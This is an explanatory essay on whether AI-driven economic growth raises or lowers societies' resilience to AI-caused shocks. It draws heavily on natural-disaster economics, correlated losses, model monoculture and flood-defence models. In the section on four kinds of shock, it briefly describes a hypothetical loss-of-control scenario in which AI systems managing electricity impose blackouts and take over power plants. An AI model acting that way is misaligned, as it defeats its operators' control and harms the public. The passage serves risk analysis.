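# Does AI-Driven Economic Growth Make Societies More or Less Resilient to Shocks Caused by AI?

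## How growth can raise or lower the losses from a shock

AI-driven growth is a rise in output per person that comes from building or using AI. An AI-caused shock is sudden, widespread harm from AI systems that fail, that people misuse, that act against their operators' intent, or that disrupt markets and jobs. It is an open question whether such growth leaves people safer from such shocks, and there are good arguments on both sides.

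The optimistic argument is that growth has long made societies safer. Richer societies built better sanitation, stronger health systems, safer workplaces and more capable governments, and they paid the scientists who now watch for asteroids and supervolcanoes. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, reviews this record in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture published by the Australian Treasury. The economist Matthew Kahn found that rich countries lose fewer lives to natural disasters than poor ones, although disasters strike them about as often. If AI raises incomes, people can buy more of the same protection. Money is also more flexible than any specific safeguard, because a government can spend it on whatever turns out to be necessary, including the response to a shock that nobody foresaw.

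Pessimists can accept all of this, because they argue that the activity that produces the wealth also produces the danger. The sociologist Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, held that advanced societies systematically produce risks along with their wealth. Leigh gives an economic reason to expect this from AI. A company that builds a more capable system keeps much of the profit, whereas the benefits of a safer system go largely to rivals, other countries and people not yet born, so investment tilts towards capability. On this view, growth can also leave a whole economy dependent on a few suppliers and a few AI models. Firms that let their older way of working lapse because AI is cheaper have nothing to return to when the AI stops working.

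### The parts of a loss

Both arguments are easier to test using the standard terms with which disaster researchers analyze losses: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *From Poverty to Disaster and Back* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2020), a World Bank review of research on poverty and natural disasters, uses all three. A hazard is an event that could do harm, regardless of who or what is in its way. Exposure means the people, assets and activities that the hazard would reach. Vulnerability is the share of these that people lose when the hazard strikes. In a flood, for example, the water is the hazard, the houses on the flood plain are the exposure, and houses with mud walls are more vulnerable than houses with brick ones. The terms also apply beyond natural disasters, since the United Nations definition of a hazard, in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, covers human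 activity as well as natural events.

Those three terms describe the loss of assets, which is the cost of repairing or replacing what was damaged. The loss of wellbeing can be greater for poorer households even when they lose less money. After the Mumbai floods of 2005, surveyed households earning around 270,000 rupees a year had lost about 78,000 rupees on average, or 31% of a year's income. Households earning under 60,000 had lost about 46,000, or 85% of a year's income. People near subsistence cannot make up such a sum by cutting back on luxuries, so they eat less or take a child out of school.

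Hallegatte and colleagues therefore add resilience, the ability to keep losses of wellbeing small after a shock and to recover quickly. The World Bank's *Unbreakable* measures this as the ratio of asset losses to wellbeing losses. At a resilience of 50%, one dollar of damage reduces wellbeing as much as a two-dollar fall in national consumption shared evenly. According to the World Bank's *Building disaster resilience among the vulnerable*, Malawi's risk to assets from disasters is 1.01% of GDP. Dividing by the country's resilience of 59.6% gives a risk to wellbeing of 1.69% of GDP. The measure leaves out deaths, injuries and political upheaval, and these large gaps matter for AI.

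Rich countries are more resilient on the whole. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) estimated resilience for 132 countries and found that a 10% higher GDP per person goes with only a 0.9 percentage point gain in resilience. The gain came indirectly, through things that tend to accompany higher income, such as formal jobs, access to finance and wider social protection. AI-driven growth may therefore not protect people automatically. If output rises while formal employment falls, one of the ways that income improves resilience weakens even as the country gets richer.

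A buffer is a stock of savings, insurance, public funds or spare supplies that people can draw on after a shock, such as a hospital's cash reserves. Redundancy is a second, independent way of doing something when the first way fails, such as hospital staff being able to run the wards on paper when the computers go down. Cash is of little use to the hospital on the night of the failure unless it can buy working computers.

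### Growth in the loss formula

For assets, the expected yearly loss is a product of three numbers:

expected yearly loss = probability of the shock × value exposed × share lost

Suppose a society has an income of 100, all of it exposed to a shock that has a 2% chance of striking in any year and destroys 20% of the income it reaches. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × 100 × 0.20 = 0.4, or 0.4% of income. Now suppose the society's income doubles, which also doubles the value exposed, and better protection halves the share lost.

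| | Income | Probability per year | Value exposed | Share lost | Expected loss | Loss as % of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 100 | 2% | 100 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| After growth, same hazard | 200 | 2% | 200 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| After growth, likelier hazard | 200 | 3% | 200 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.3% |

If the hazard is unchanged, the society loses as much as before, but the loss is half as large relative to its income. If growth also raises the probability to 3%, the expected loss rises by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, but still falls as a share of income, from 0.4% to 0.3%. The probability would have to reach 4% for the expected loss to return to its original share of income. As long as the value exposed keeps pace with income, the relative loss falls if protection improves by a larger factor than the probability increases.

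Exposure can also grow faster than income. Suppose the accumulated wealth exposed to the shock triples to 300 while income doubles. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss is then 0.9, or 0.45% of income, which is a larger share than at the start even though protection is twice as good. AI could plausibly increase exposure this way, since companies that hand over their accounts, customer records and factory controls to the same system expose all of them at once.

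### Losses that strike together

Societies with the same average losses can differ in how often they have a ruinous year. Imagine ten equal regions, each with a 2% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, the probability that three or more fail in the same year is about 0.09%, or roughly once in 1,160 years. If they all depend on the same thing and fail only when it does, the probability that all ten fail together is 2%, or once in fifty years. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases.

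The two arrangements affect the people living there very differently. If regions fail independently, one is in trouble about every five or six years, and at least seven others can nearly always send food, engineers and money. A common fund large enough to rebuild two regions would be enough in all but that one year in 1,160. If the failures share a cause, there are usually decades of calm, which are easily mistaken for safety, and then every region fails at once and none can help the others. The same fund then covers only a fifth of the damage. Losses that strike many places or firms at once, leaving few able to help the others, are called correlated losses.

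Growth can push a society from frequent small losses towards rare large ones. Hallegatte and colleagues describe how this happens with natural hazards. A country that grows richer builds drains and dikes against the common floods. The safer land attracts investment, so a flood that exceeds what the dikes can hold damages more property. The country ends up with "rarer but larger disasters". Hallegatte and colleagues still regard the investment as worthwhile on average, provided that the country prepares for floods that exceed its defences.

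The insurance market offers an early sign of how correlated losses from AI can weaken a buffer against shocks. An insurer can pay for one burnt warehouse because thousands of other customers had no fire that year. A defect in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of unrelated customers at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers want these exclusions partly because losses could be correlated, but also because they have little data on past losses and cannot see how their customers use AI. Some insurers that requested the exclusions have not yet used them, but if exclusions become normal, companies will have less insurance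 against AI-related damage even as they use more AI.

Redundancy has a similar weakness, because a backup system helps only if it works when the first one fails. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies to AI, programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Two copies of one AI model have much more in common than two programmers do, so they are probably even more likely to fail together.

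Different models turn out to have a good deal in common as well. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If *N* traders have an average correlation of ρ in this unexplained part, and a single trader's variance is σ², then the variance of their average is

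(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which sets a floor on the variance. In the experiment, the floor was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models were also more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. A society that spreads its business over several AI suppliers may therefore get less redundancy than it expects.

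Sharing a model is not necessarily bad. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop variety raises the risk of total failure. Market simulations by Ross and colleagues support their caution. When information was accurate, a larger share of AI traders kept prices closer to true value. AI traders drove prices away from true value only when every trader read the same false commentary, and the errors were five to seven times the baseline when AI traders made up the whole market. The researchers built this common error into the simulation, so the results do not show how often one would arise in real markets. The results do fit the example of the ten regions. If a shared system cuts the chance of failure from 2% to 1%, the expected loss halves, but all ten regions still fail together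 in the bad year.

### Four kinds of AI-caused shock

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. For studying shocks, it helps to split malfunctions into errors and loss of control, which makes four kinds of risk. Operators can switch off a system that makes errors, but they may be unable to switch off one that has escaped their control.

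- **Failure.** An AI system does its job badly or stops working. A model that many hospitals use might, after an update, begin to make the same wrong diagnosis in all of them.
- **Misuse.** People use AI to do harm. In 2024 criminals impersonated executives of the engineering firm Arup in deepfake video calls and obtained about $25 million, a case that Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, recounts. One such fraud is a crime against one company. Thousands in the same week would be a shock.
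- **Economic disruption.** AI works as intended and upsets markets or jobs. A sudden fall in demand for office workers would be an example. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, which ends in December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.
- **Loss of control.** AI systems act against their operators' intent, and nobody can readily stop them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI systems with the task of managing electricity demand impose longer and longer blackouts, then take over power plants and hold back battery production. Its cost estimate assumes that 5% to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, and the midpoint is $2.26 trillion. The figure prices an imagined event and gives no indication of how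 likely it is.

### Hazards that growth creates

Economic growth does not make earthquakes more likely, so researchers who compare rich and poor countries after earthquakes can treat the hazard as given and study how wealth affects exposure, vulnerability and resilience. (This works less well for weather, since emissions from economic activity change the climate.) With AI, the likelihood of a shock, which is the first number in the formula, can change too, because growth and danger can have the same source. For example, an AI agent's ability to run a company's software without supervision makes it valuable, but also lets it do more damage when it makes a mistake or a criminal directs it. We can therefore use evidence from natural disasters to study the share lost and the recovery, but not how much likelier the shock becomes.

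In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh makes the probability of human extinction depend on two stocks: dangerous capability, which raises it, and defensive capacity, which lowers it. The same approach works for smaller shocks. AI-driven growth can add to both stocks. For example, the same AI model can help an attacker find a flaw in a program and help the program's owner repair it. Whether the probability rises depends on which stock grows faster and on the kind of growth. A railway that uses AI to plan its timetables increases output but adds little to anyone's ability to do harm. For catastrophes that allow no recovery, the probability matters more than anything else in the formula, because no later income can make up for the loss.

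The link between growth and danger differs among the four kinds of shock. It is strongest for economic disruption, where replacing workers can both produce the extra output and be the shock. For failures, growth may matter mainly because it increases exposure. A model can become more reliable every year while the number of firms that would stop operating without it grows faster. Misuse and loss of control depend more on what the systems can do, and the harm can also cross borders. Criminals can use a model built in one country against people in another, who may have gained little from the growth and have few buffers.

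## Deaths from natural disasters in rich and poor countries

The best evidence that wealth protects people comes from natural disasters, because researchers have records of thousands of them in countries at every level of income. Many trace the statistical study of the question to Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), which covered 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Its central result, as reported in Cavallo and Noy's *The Economics of Natural Disasters* (2010), is that in 1990 a country with an income below $2,000 per person typically lost 9.4 people per million to disasters, while a country with an income above $14,000 lost 1.8. Disasters in the rich countries were at least as frequent and severe.

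Studies of this kind fit an equation to the records of many countries over many years:

*D* = α + β*X* + ε

*D* is the number of deaths in a country in one year. *X* stands for the things that might affect it, such as income, the strength of an earthquake or the quality of government, and β measures how deaths change with each of them when the others stay the same. ε covers the factors left out of *X*. Countries have few or no deaths in most years and tens of thousands in a rare year, and ordinary regression is poorly suited to such skewed data. Kahn therefore used a zero-inflated negative binomial model, according to the literature review in Parida, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2022), *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll*. Roughly speaking, the model estimates both the chance that a country has no deaths in a year and the likely toll if it has some.

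Kahn's figures allow a rough estimate of how much deaths fall when income doubles. Incomes in the two groups differ at least sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, and deaths differ by a factor of 5.2. Each doubling is therefore associated with a fall in deaths of at most about 45%. At that rate, a country that starts with 9.4 deaths per million a year would reduce them by about four per million with its first doubling and by little more than one with its third.

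### Deaths among the people exposed

A country can have a low death toll because few of its people live where storms and floods occur. To account for this, Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, divided deaths by the number of people exposed to get a mortality rate, and damage by the GDP exposed to get a loss rate. They used 16,412 weather disasters between 1980 and 2016 from the records of the reinsurer Munich Re. The records give the centre of each disaster but not its extent, so the researchers drew a circle around each centre and used maps to estimate the population and GDP inside it. For river and coastal floods, they counted only the flood plains within the circle. Because any single radius would be arbitrary, they repeated the analysis with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 kilometres.

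Formetta and Feyen found that vulnerability fell whichever circle they used. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the mortality rate dropped by a factor of 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly 5. Poorer countries improved faster, but in the later decade their mortality rate was still 4.4 times that of richer countries, and their loss rate was almost 4 times as high. Mortality in poorer countries was only 1.5 times as high for general floods, but about 9 times as high for coastal floods and windstorms. Formetta and Feyen point out that sea defences may be affordable only above a certain level of wealth, and that protection against wind requires better buildings over very wide areas.

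Formetta and Feyen also sorted the disasters into 15 equal groups by the country's income at the time. Vulnerability fell steeply with income among the poorest groups and more and more slowly after that. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because in the power law they fitted, each doubling of income reduces deaths by the same percentage, which saves more lives where more people are dying. Poor countries probably also have cheaper options left, such as storm warnings and evacuation plans, which rich countries adopted long ago. At very low incomes, deaths may even rise with income. In 19 Indian states between 1980 and 2011, Parida and colleagues found that flood deaths rose with income up to about $882 per person and fell only above that level. They suggest that people and governments with very little money spend it on basic needs before safety.

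In disasters since 2000, 130 people died per million living in the affected areas of low-income countries, compared with 18 per million in high-income countries, according to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Economic losses, poverty & disasters*.

Less developed regions fared worse than more developed ones even in floods and storms of similar intensity, so fiercer weather in poor countries doesn't fully explain the differences above. This finding comes from *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026), which used weather data for 7,061 disasters between 1990 and 2020 and grouped regions within countries by the Human Development Index. Across the whole sample, an exposed resident of the least developed regions was three times as likely to die in a flood as a resident of the most developed, and 8.2 times as likely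 to die in a storm. The storm estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 23. Because the index combines income with health and education, these results can't isolate the effect of income.

Longer records show improvement too. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (Chavez-Demoulin, Jondeau and Mhalla, 2021) adjusted past deaths for population growth and found that weather disasters killed about 77,000 people a year in 1960–1979 and about 27,000 a year in 2000–2019. The average flood killed 493 people in the earlier period and 37 in the later one. The fall in that average exaggerates the progress, because databases now include many mild disasters they would once have missed. The yearly total, which fell by about two-thirds, is a more reliable measure.

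In December 2025, the geophysicist Cael published an analysis of nearly 2,000 of the deadliest floods, storms and episodes of extreme heat or cold since 1988. Cael modelled the frequency of deadly events separately from the number of people they kill, and let both change over time. According to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, floods and storms in Asia became both less frequent and less deadly. On a conservative estimate, this saved about 350,000 lives, and the most plausible explanation is that development, warning systems and emergency services made people less vulnerable. In Africa, deadly floods and storms became more frequent, mainly because the population of flood-prone areas grew.

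### Gaps in the records

UNDRR found that high-income countries reported economic losses for 53% of their disasters between 1998 and 2017, while low-income countries did so for only 13%. Any comparison of losses therefore rests on a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of the disasters in poor countries. Death counts are more complete. In the data that Teber and colleagues used, the death toll was missing for 20% of disasters in the least developed regions and 28% in the most developed, while economic losses were missing for 80% and 48%. The evidence linking wealth to fewer deaths is therefore firmer than the evidence linking it to smaller economic losses.

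Another gap in the data makes wealth look less protective than it is. Kahn and most later researchers used EM-DAT, a public database that includes an event only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international aid. A storm that does little harm in a well-protected country never enters the database, so an average over recorded disasters omits cases where protection worked. Consistent with this, Teber and colleagues found that recorded disasters in highly developed regions involved more extreme weather, on average, than those elsewhere.

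### Income or government

None of this proves that wealth itself saves lives. A third factor might make countries both rich and safe, which statisticians call confounding. For example, an honest and competent government can attract investment, which raises incomes, and enforce building codes, which saves lives. Disasters can also affect income, since repeated disasters help to keep some countries poor. This matters for AI-driven growth because it could raise a country's income quickly without improving its government, and might even weaken its tax base.

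Kahn found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions, and Cavallo and Noy list three other studies that agree on institutions. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* reaches a similar result for floods between 2000 and 2018, and also links peace to fewer deaths. One explanation is state capacity, a government's ability to raise taxes and deliver public services. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, gives the example of the Netherlands, which began its major dike-building programme soon after a new constitution in the 1840s created a strong central government accountable to a broad share of the population. Private wealth alone would not have produced the dikes, because a household that paid for one could not exclude its neighbours from the protection.

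Tol used a database that includes earthquakes, storms and floods whether or not they caused harm. Richer countries and countries that collected more tax were less likely to have any deaths when an extreme event struck. But among events that killed someone, countries with larger public sectors had higher death rates. Tol attributes this to larger states preventing deaths in smaller events, which leaves only the severe ones in the comparison. Measures of state capacity were not significantly associated with deaths in the EM-DAT records.

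When Tol compared each country only with itself over time, only the effects of income and the event's severity remained. State capacity may still matter, but it changes so slowly that a few decades of data can hardly reveal its effect.

An influential 2007 study by Toya and Skidmore linked higher income to fewer deaths per disaster. Mercer and Reed (2013), in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"*, re-examined that study, adding controls for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, and for changes over time that affect every country, such as better weather forecasts. Higher income was usually associated with significantly fewer deaths when they used either control alone, but the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they used both. Income rises over time in most countries, so it is hard to separate the lives that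 higher income saved from those that better technology would have saved anyway.

A rough calculation supports the suspicion that technology caused much of the fall in deaths. If each doubling of income cuts deaths by at most 45%, as Kahn's figures imply, then income alone could explain the 6.5-fold fall that Formetta and Feyen measured only if incomes had risen about ninefold. World income per person grew far less than that between the 1980s and the 2010s. However, Mercer and Reed held schooling, trade, banking and the size of government constant. Countries become safer partly by spending on schools and public services, so an estimate that holds these constant leaves out part of income's effect.

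### Chile and Haiti in 2010

The earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 killed between 200,000 and 250,000 people, by Cavallo and Noy's estimate, and did damage worth more than the country's yearly GDP. The earthquake in Chile that February was far stronger, yet the official count three months later was below 1,000 deaths. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Are Chile's building codes getting too much credit?*, income per person was eleven times higher in Chile. On Kahn's figures, an elevenfold difference in income would reduce deaths by a factor of about eight. The actual difference in deaths was more than 200-fold, so most of it must have causes other than income.

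Building codes are one possible explanation for Chile's lower death toll. Chile's codes were comparable to California's, according to Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, while Haiti's were missing or badly enforced. Chileans also had more experience with earthquakes. Their country had the largest on record in 1960, whereas no living Haitian had been through an earthquake at home. But the hazards differed too. The New Zealand Herald reported that the Chilean earthquake began offshore, about 34 kilometres down, and the Haitian one began at the edge of the capital, about 13 kilometres down. Giant earthquakes such as Chile's also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which are less likely to knock down walls.

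Comparing earthquakes of equal magnitude does not isolate the effect of wealth, because deaths also depend on how close an earthquake is to a city. An earthquake in New Zealand in 2010 had the same magnitude as Haiti's, 7.0, and killed nobody. Less than six months later, a weaker earthquake much closer to the centre of Christchurch killed 185 people.

Better evidence on government comes from comparing many countries with others of similar income. PreventionWeb's *Extent of corruption in countries around the world tied to earthquake fatalities* describes work by the seismologists Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham, who calculated how corrupt each country would be if corruption depended only on income. They found that 83% of deaths from building collapses in earthquakes over three decades occurred in countries more corrupt than their income would predict. A builder who bribes an inspector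 can put up a weak building even in a fairly rich country. The 83% figure does not measure how much corruption adds to the danger, because that would also require knowing what share of the world's people in earthquake zones live in those countries.

Growth can even raise the death toll from earthquakes for a time. The UN disaster office, then called UNISDR, warns in its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* that this happens when the number of people exposed rises faster than building standards improve. A new apartment block may not go through an earthquake for decades, so a country can grow for a long time before anyone discovers that its buildings are unsafe.

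### The value of a further doubling

Most AI-driven growth will probably occur in countries that are already rich, which have few disaster deaths left to prevent. If doubling income halved the death rate everywhere, UNDRR's figures imply that it would save 65 lives per million people exposed in low-income countries and nine per million in high-income countries.

Even the percentage is very uncertain for rich countries. Economists express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in deaths that goes with a 1% rise in income. If the elasticity is *e*, doubling income multiplies deaths by 2 to the power *e*. Mercer and Reed's estimates for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, vary enormously depending on the control variables.

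| Estimate in Mercer and Reed | Elasticity | Deaths per disaster after income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, original study | −0.15 | 10% fewer |
| OECD, original study | −1.53 | 65% fewer |
| OECD, with controls for year | −0.34 | 21% fewer |
| OECD, with controls for year and country (10 countries) | −0.18 | 12% fewer |
| OECD, with controls for year and country (7 countries) | +0.05 | 4% more |

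None of the last three estimates differs significantly from zero, but they don't rule out a large benefit. The one for ten countries has a standard error of about 1.2, so the original −1.53 is well within its margin of error. The original estimate is also limited evidence about today's rich countries. Incomes in its OECD sample ranged from about $4,700 to $33,300 per person, so it largely reflects differences between poorer and richer members. No country in the data had twice the income of a rich country today.

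Teber and colleagues found signs that the benefit of development levels off. By 2020, the typical death rate in regions of medium and high development had fallen to about the level of the most developed regions. People in high-development regions were still 2.4 times as likely to die in a flood as people in the most developed regions, but less than half as likely to die in a storm.

Wealth also does less to prevent disruption than to prevent death. In the second-highest group, the share of exposed people affected by disasters rose between 1990 and 2020, even as death rates fell. A study of 303 floods in 72 countries, *Socioeconomic predictors of vulnerability to flood-induced displacement*, found that GDP per person was relatively unimportant in explaining how many people had to leave their homes. Many AI-caused shocks, such as a failure of payment systems, would disrupt far more lives than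 they ended, so death tolls from natural disasters may overstate how much wealth would protect against them.

Heatwaves are the clearest case in which wealth failed to prevent deaths. Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues found that recorded heatwave deaths rose from 147 a year in 1960–1979 to 7,870 a year in 2000–2019. The 2003 heatwave in Europe and the 2010 heatwave in Russia caused about four-fifths of the deaths in the later period. Poor countries fail to record many heat deaths, which makes rich countries look worse by comparison, and rich countries have more old people, who are more vulnerable to heat. Even so, the 2003 heatwave killed about 70,000 people in some of the richest societies in history. These societies had spent heavily on protection against other hazards, such as flood defences and strong roofs, which did not protect people from heat.

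Formetta and Feyen cite research showing that vulnerability to heat in developed countries has since declined, but these countries learned only after many people had died. A country that doubles its income through AI could afford far better protection against AI-caused shocks. But it might not buy that protection in advance, just as Europe did not protect itself better against heat before 2003, though it could have afforded to.

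## Damage from floods and storms as economies grow

The money lost in disasters can rise with income even while deaths fall. A day's warning gives families time to leave before a storm, but it doesn't protect their houses. Growth also puts more buildings on the coast, and more expensive ones, so the next storm can destroy more property.

In *Risk and Adaptation*, Bakkensen and Mendelsohn (2014) estimated how deaths and damage from tropical cyclones between 1960 and 2010 varied with income, allowing for each storm's strength and for population density. Across countries, a doubling of income per person went with about 35% fewer deaths and roughly a third more damage. If people did not adapt as they grew richer, damage would double too. Within individual countries over time, a doubling of income went with 9% to 14% fewer deaths and no clear change in damage. These results are consistent with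 Formetta and Feyen's finding that losses fell per dollar of exposed GDP, because losing a smaller share of a much larger stock of buildings can still mean more damage in total.

### Risk that rises before it falls

In the poorest countries, growth may make disasters worse for a while. *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?* (Kellenberg and Mobarak, 2008) analyzed data by country and year, allowing the effect of income to change direction. Risk rose with income until GDP per person reached $5,044 for floods, $4,688 for windstorms and $3,360 for landslides, and then fell.

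Kellenberg and Mobarak explain the curve by the choices people make as they earn more, such as where to live and how much to spend on safety. Hallegatte (2012), in the World Bank working paper *An Exploration of the Link between Development, Economic Growth, and Natural Risk*, describes one such choice, in which people move to cities for higher wages and build on the flood plain because safe land is scarce and expensive. Drains and sound buildings come later, when the city can pay for them.

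Kellenberg and Mobarak found no such curve for earthquakes or extreme temperatures, where people's choices affect their exposure less. This supports their explanation, because a general flaw in the data would probably have produced the curve for every hazard. Hallegatte cites the result as evidence about deaths, so the curve may reflect where people live more than the cost of rebuilding.

### A model of rational risk-taking

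Hallegatte built a model in which damage rises even though everyone is rational and well informed, so rising damage doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless.

The model starts from the fact that dangerous places are often productive. Ports have to be on the coast, and most large cities grew up on rivers because water transport is cheap. Hallegatte cites an estimate that the same labour and capital produce 85% more in China's coastal regions than inland. An earlier version of the model, *How economic growth and rational decisions can make disaster losses grow faster* (2011), assumed that risky places were more productive. The 2012 version makes only the weaker assumption that some activities have to be in risky places and that activities in safe places cannot fully replace them.

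The economy has two kinds of capital, meaning buildings, machines and other productive property. *R* is the capital in places that can flood, and *S* is the capital in safe places. A flood comes with probability *p* each year and destroys a fraction *X* of *R*, so the average yearly loss is *pXR*. Defences lower *p* at a yearly cost of *C*, and they do nothing to reduce the damage once the water is over the top. With an interest rate of *r*, the surplus that society expects each year is

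surplus = output − *C* − *r*(*R* + *S*) − *pXR*

A planner chooses *R*, *S* and *p* to make this as large as possible. Two rules follow:

- Build in the risky place until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover interest, its expected flood loss (*pX*) and any extra protection it needs.
- Strengthen the defences until the cost of lowering *p* a little further equals the flood damage this would avoid, which is proportional to *XR*.

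The two rules reinforce each other. When more capital is at risk, stronger defences are worth buying. Those defences lower the expected loss on each new building, which makes more building worthwhile. As productivity grows, floods become rarer but more destructive. The extra risk-taking also speeds up growth, because it lets people use places that were once too dangerous.

The size of this effect depends on how the cost of protection grows. In Florida, new houses spread over more land that needs its own protection, so the cost rises in proportion to the capital protected. The optimal flood probability then stays constant, and average losses grow at the same rate as the economy. In New Orleans or Manhattan, new capital goes onto land that already has defences, so a wall of a given height costs the same however much capital it protects.

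For the crowded case, Hallegatte assumes that the cost of protection is proportional to *p* to the power −ν. The number ν measures how steeply the cost climbs: at the value for New Orleans, 1.66, halving the chance of a flood makes protection about three times as expensive. The best choice of *p* is then proportional to *R* to the power −1/(1 + ν), which gives

average yearly loss ∝ *R*^(ν/(1 + ν))

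In New Orleans, where ν is 1.66, doubling the capital at risk lowers the optimal flood probability by 23% and raises the average loss by 54%. Average losses therefore grow faster than income only if capital at risk grows more than (1 + ν)/ν, or 1.6, times as fast as income.

In the model, this happens at low levels of development if μ < ν/(1 + ν), where μ is the percentage by which output from the risky area rises when its capital rises by 1%. In a poor place with weak defences, expected flood damage is the main cost of building, so each improvement in the defences leads to a lot of construction. In a rich place, floods are already rare and interest is the main cost, so further improvements lead to little extra construction. Capital at risk then grows at about the same rate as the economy, and average losses grow more slowly. Where μ is above the limit, Hallegatte interprets the result as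 people gradually leaving a place that costs too much to protect.

Hallegatte applied the model to New Orleans with deliberately rough numbers. The best choice was to put $59 billion of capital at risk and accept a flood about once every 45 years, costing about $30 billion. The economy grew by 2.1% a year, capital at risk by 2.4% and average annual losses by 1.5%. If those rates held until the economy doubled, after about 33 years, a flood would come about once every 60 years and cost about $66 billion. Relative to income, average annual losses would have fallen, but the loss from a single flood would have risen. Average losses would grow faster than income only if the city earned less than $40 million a year, and it earns about $12 billion.

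These results depend on the planner in the basic model caring only about averages, which is reasonable if insurance or a national government spreads flood losses over many people. But a small country may have nobody to share the loss with. In 2004, Hurricane Ivan did damage in Grenada worth twice the country's yearly GDP. When Hallegatte made the planner averse to risk, it put less capital in the flood zone at every income level, but capital at risk still grew faster than income.

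The model also leaves out deaths, on the assumption that warnings and evacuation prevent them, and it omits disruption to businesses outside the flooded area. Hallegatte admits that real people are less rational than the model's planner. Many never look up their flood risk, and some expect insurers or the government to pay. Hallegatte concludes that some growth in damage is sensible but that actual losses are very likely growing faster than they should.

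### A dike that halves the floods

Flood losses can rise after a town builds a dike, even if the dike works. Suppose a town has $100 million of property on a flood plain, and each year there is a 4% chance of a flood that destroys half of it. The town builds a dike that halves the frequency of floods, and over the next decades the property behind it triples in value.

| | Chance of a flood per year | Property at risk | Loss in one flood | Average yearly loss |
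|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dike | 4% | $100 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| Dike, no new building | 2% | $100 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| Dike and new building | 2% | $300 million | $150 million | $3 million |

The dike halves the chance of a flood, which cuts the average loss from $2 million to $1 million a year. New building then triples the amount of property, which raises the average loss to $3 million a year, 50% more than before the dike. If the property had only doubled, the average loss would have returned to $2 million.

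The town may still have chosen well, because it comes out ahead even after the extra flood damage if the new property earns $5 million a year more than it would have earned on safe land. If the town's income has doubled, the average loss has also fallen by a quarter as a share of income. But a single flood now takes a 50% larger share of income than before, and the town may have had no practice in coping with one. The dike raised the chance of thirty years without a flood from 29% to 55%, so many residents will have no memory of the last one.

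### Building behind levees

Researchers call the growth of property behind flood defences the levee effect. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, looked for it across the United States, using records of thousands of levee systems and about 70 years of land-use data. They compared the growth of urban land behind the levees with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after construction. Growth sped up more behind the levees than in the counties after construction, though this may be partly because officials built levees where they expected towns to expand. The researchers also found that the effect had weakened over time, probably because of regulation.

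Other evidence suggests that rules can limit building in dangerous places. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) describes a study of American housing since about 2000. Developers built 844,000 homes on flood plains, fewer than if they had picked available plots at random. The same was true in more than three-quarters of the jurisdictions studied. A few places, many of them in Florida and Louisiana, accounted for most of the increase in risk.

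Such rules may push buildings just past the official line, where floods can still reach them. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,330 counties with official maps of the area that has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. In 2019, 24% of all developed land lay outside the boundary but within 250 metres of it. Developed land made up 15% of that strip, compared with 6% of the area inside the boundary and 4% of the area more than two kilometres away. Sanchez and colleagues suspect that the maps give people just outside the line a false sense of safety. However, developed land in the strip grew by 18% between 2001 and 2019, about as much as in the zones farther out. Towns have always clustered near rivers, so the concentration could be much older than the maps.

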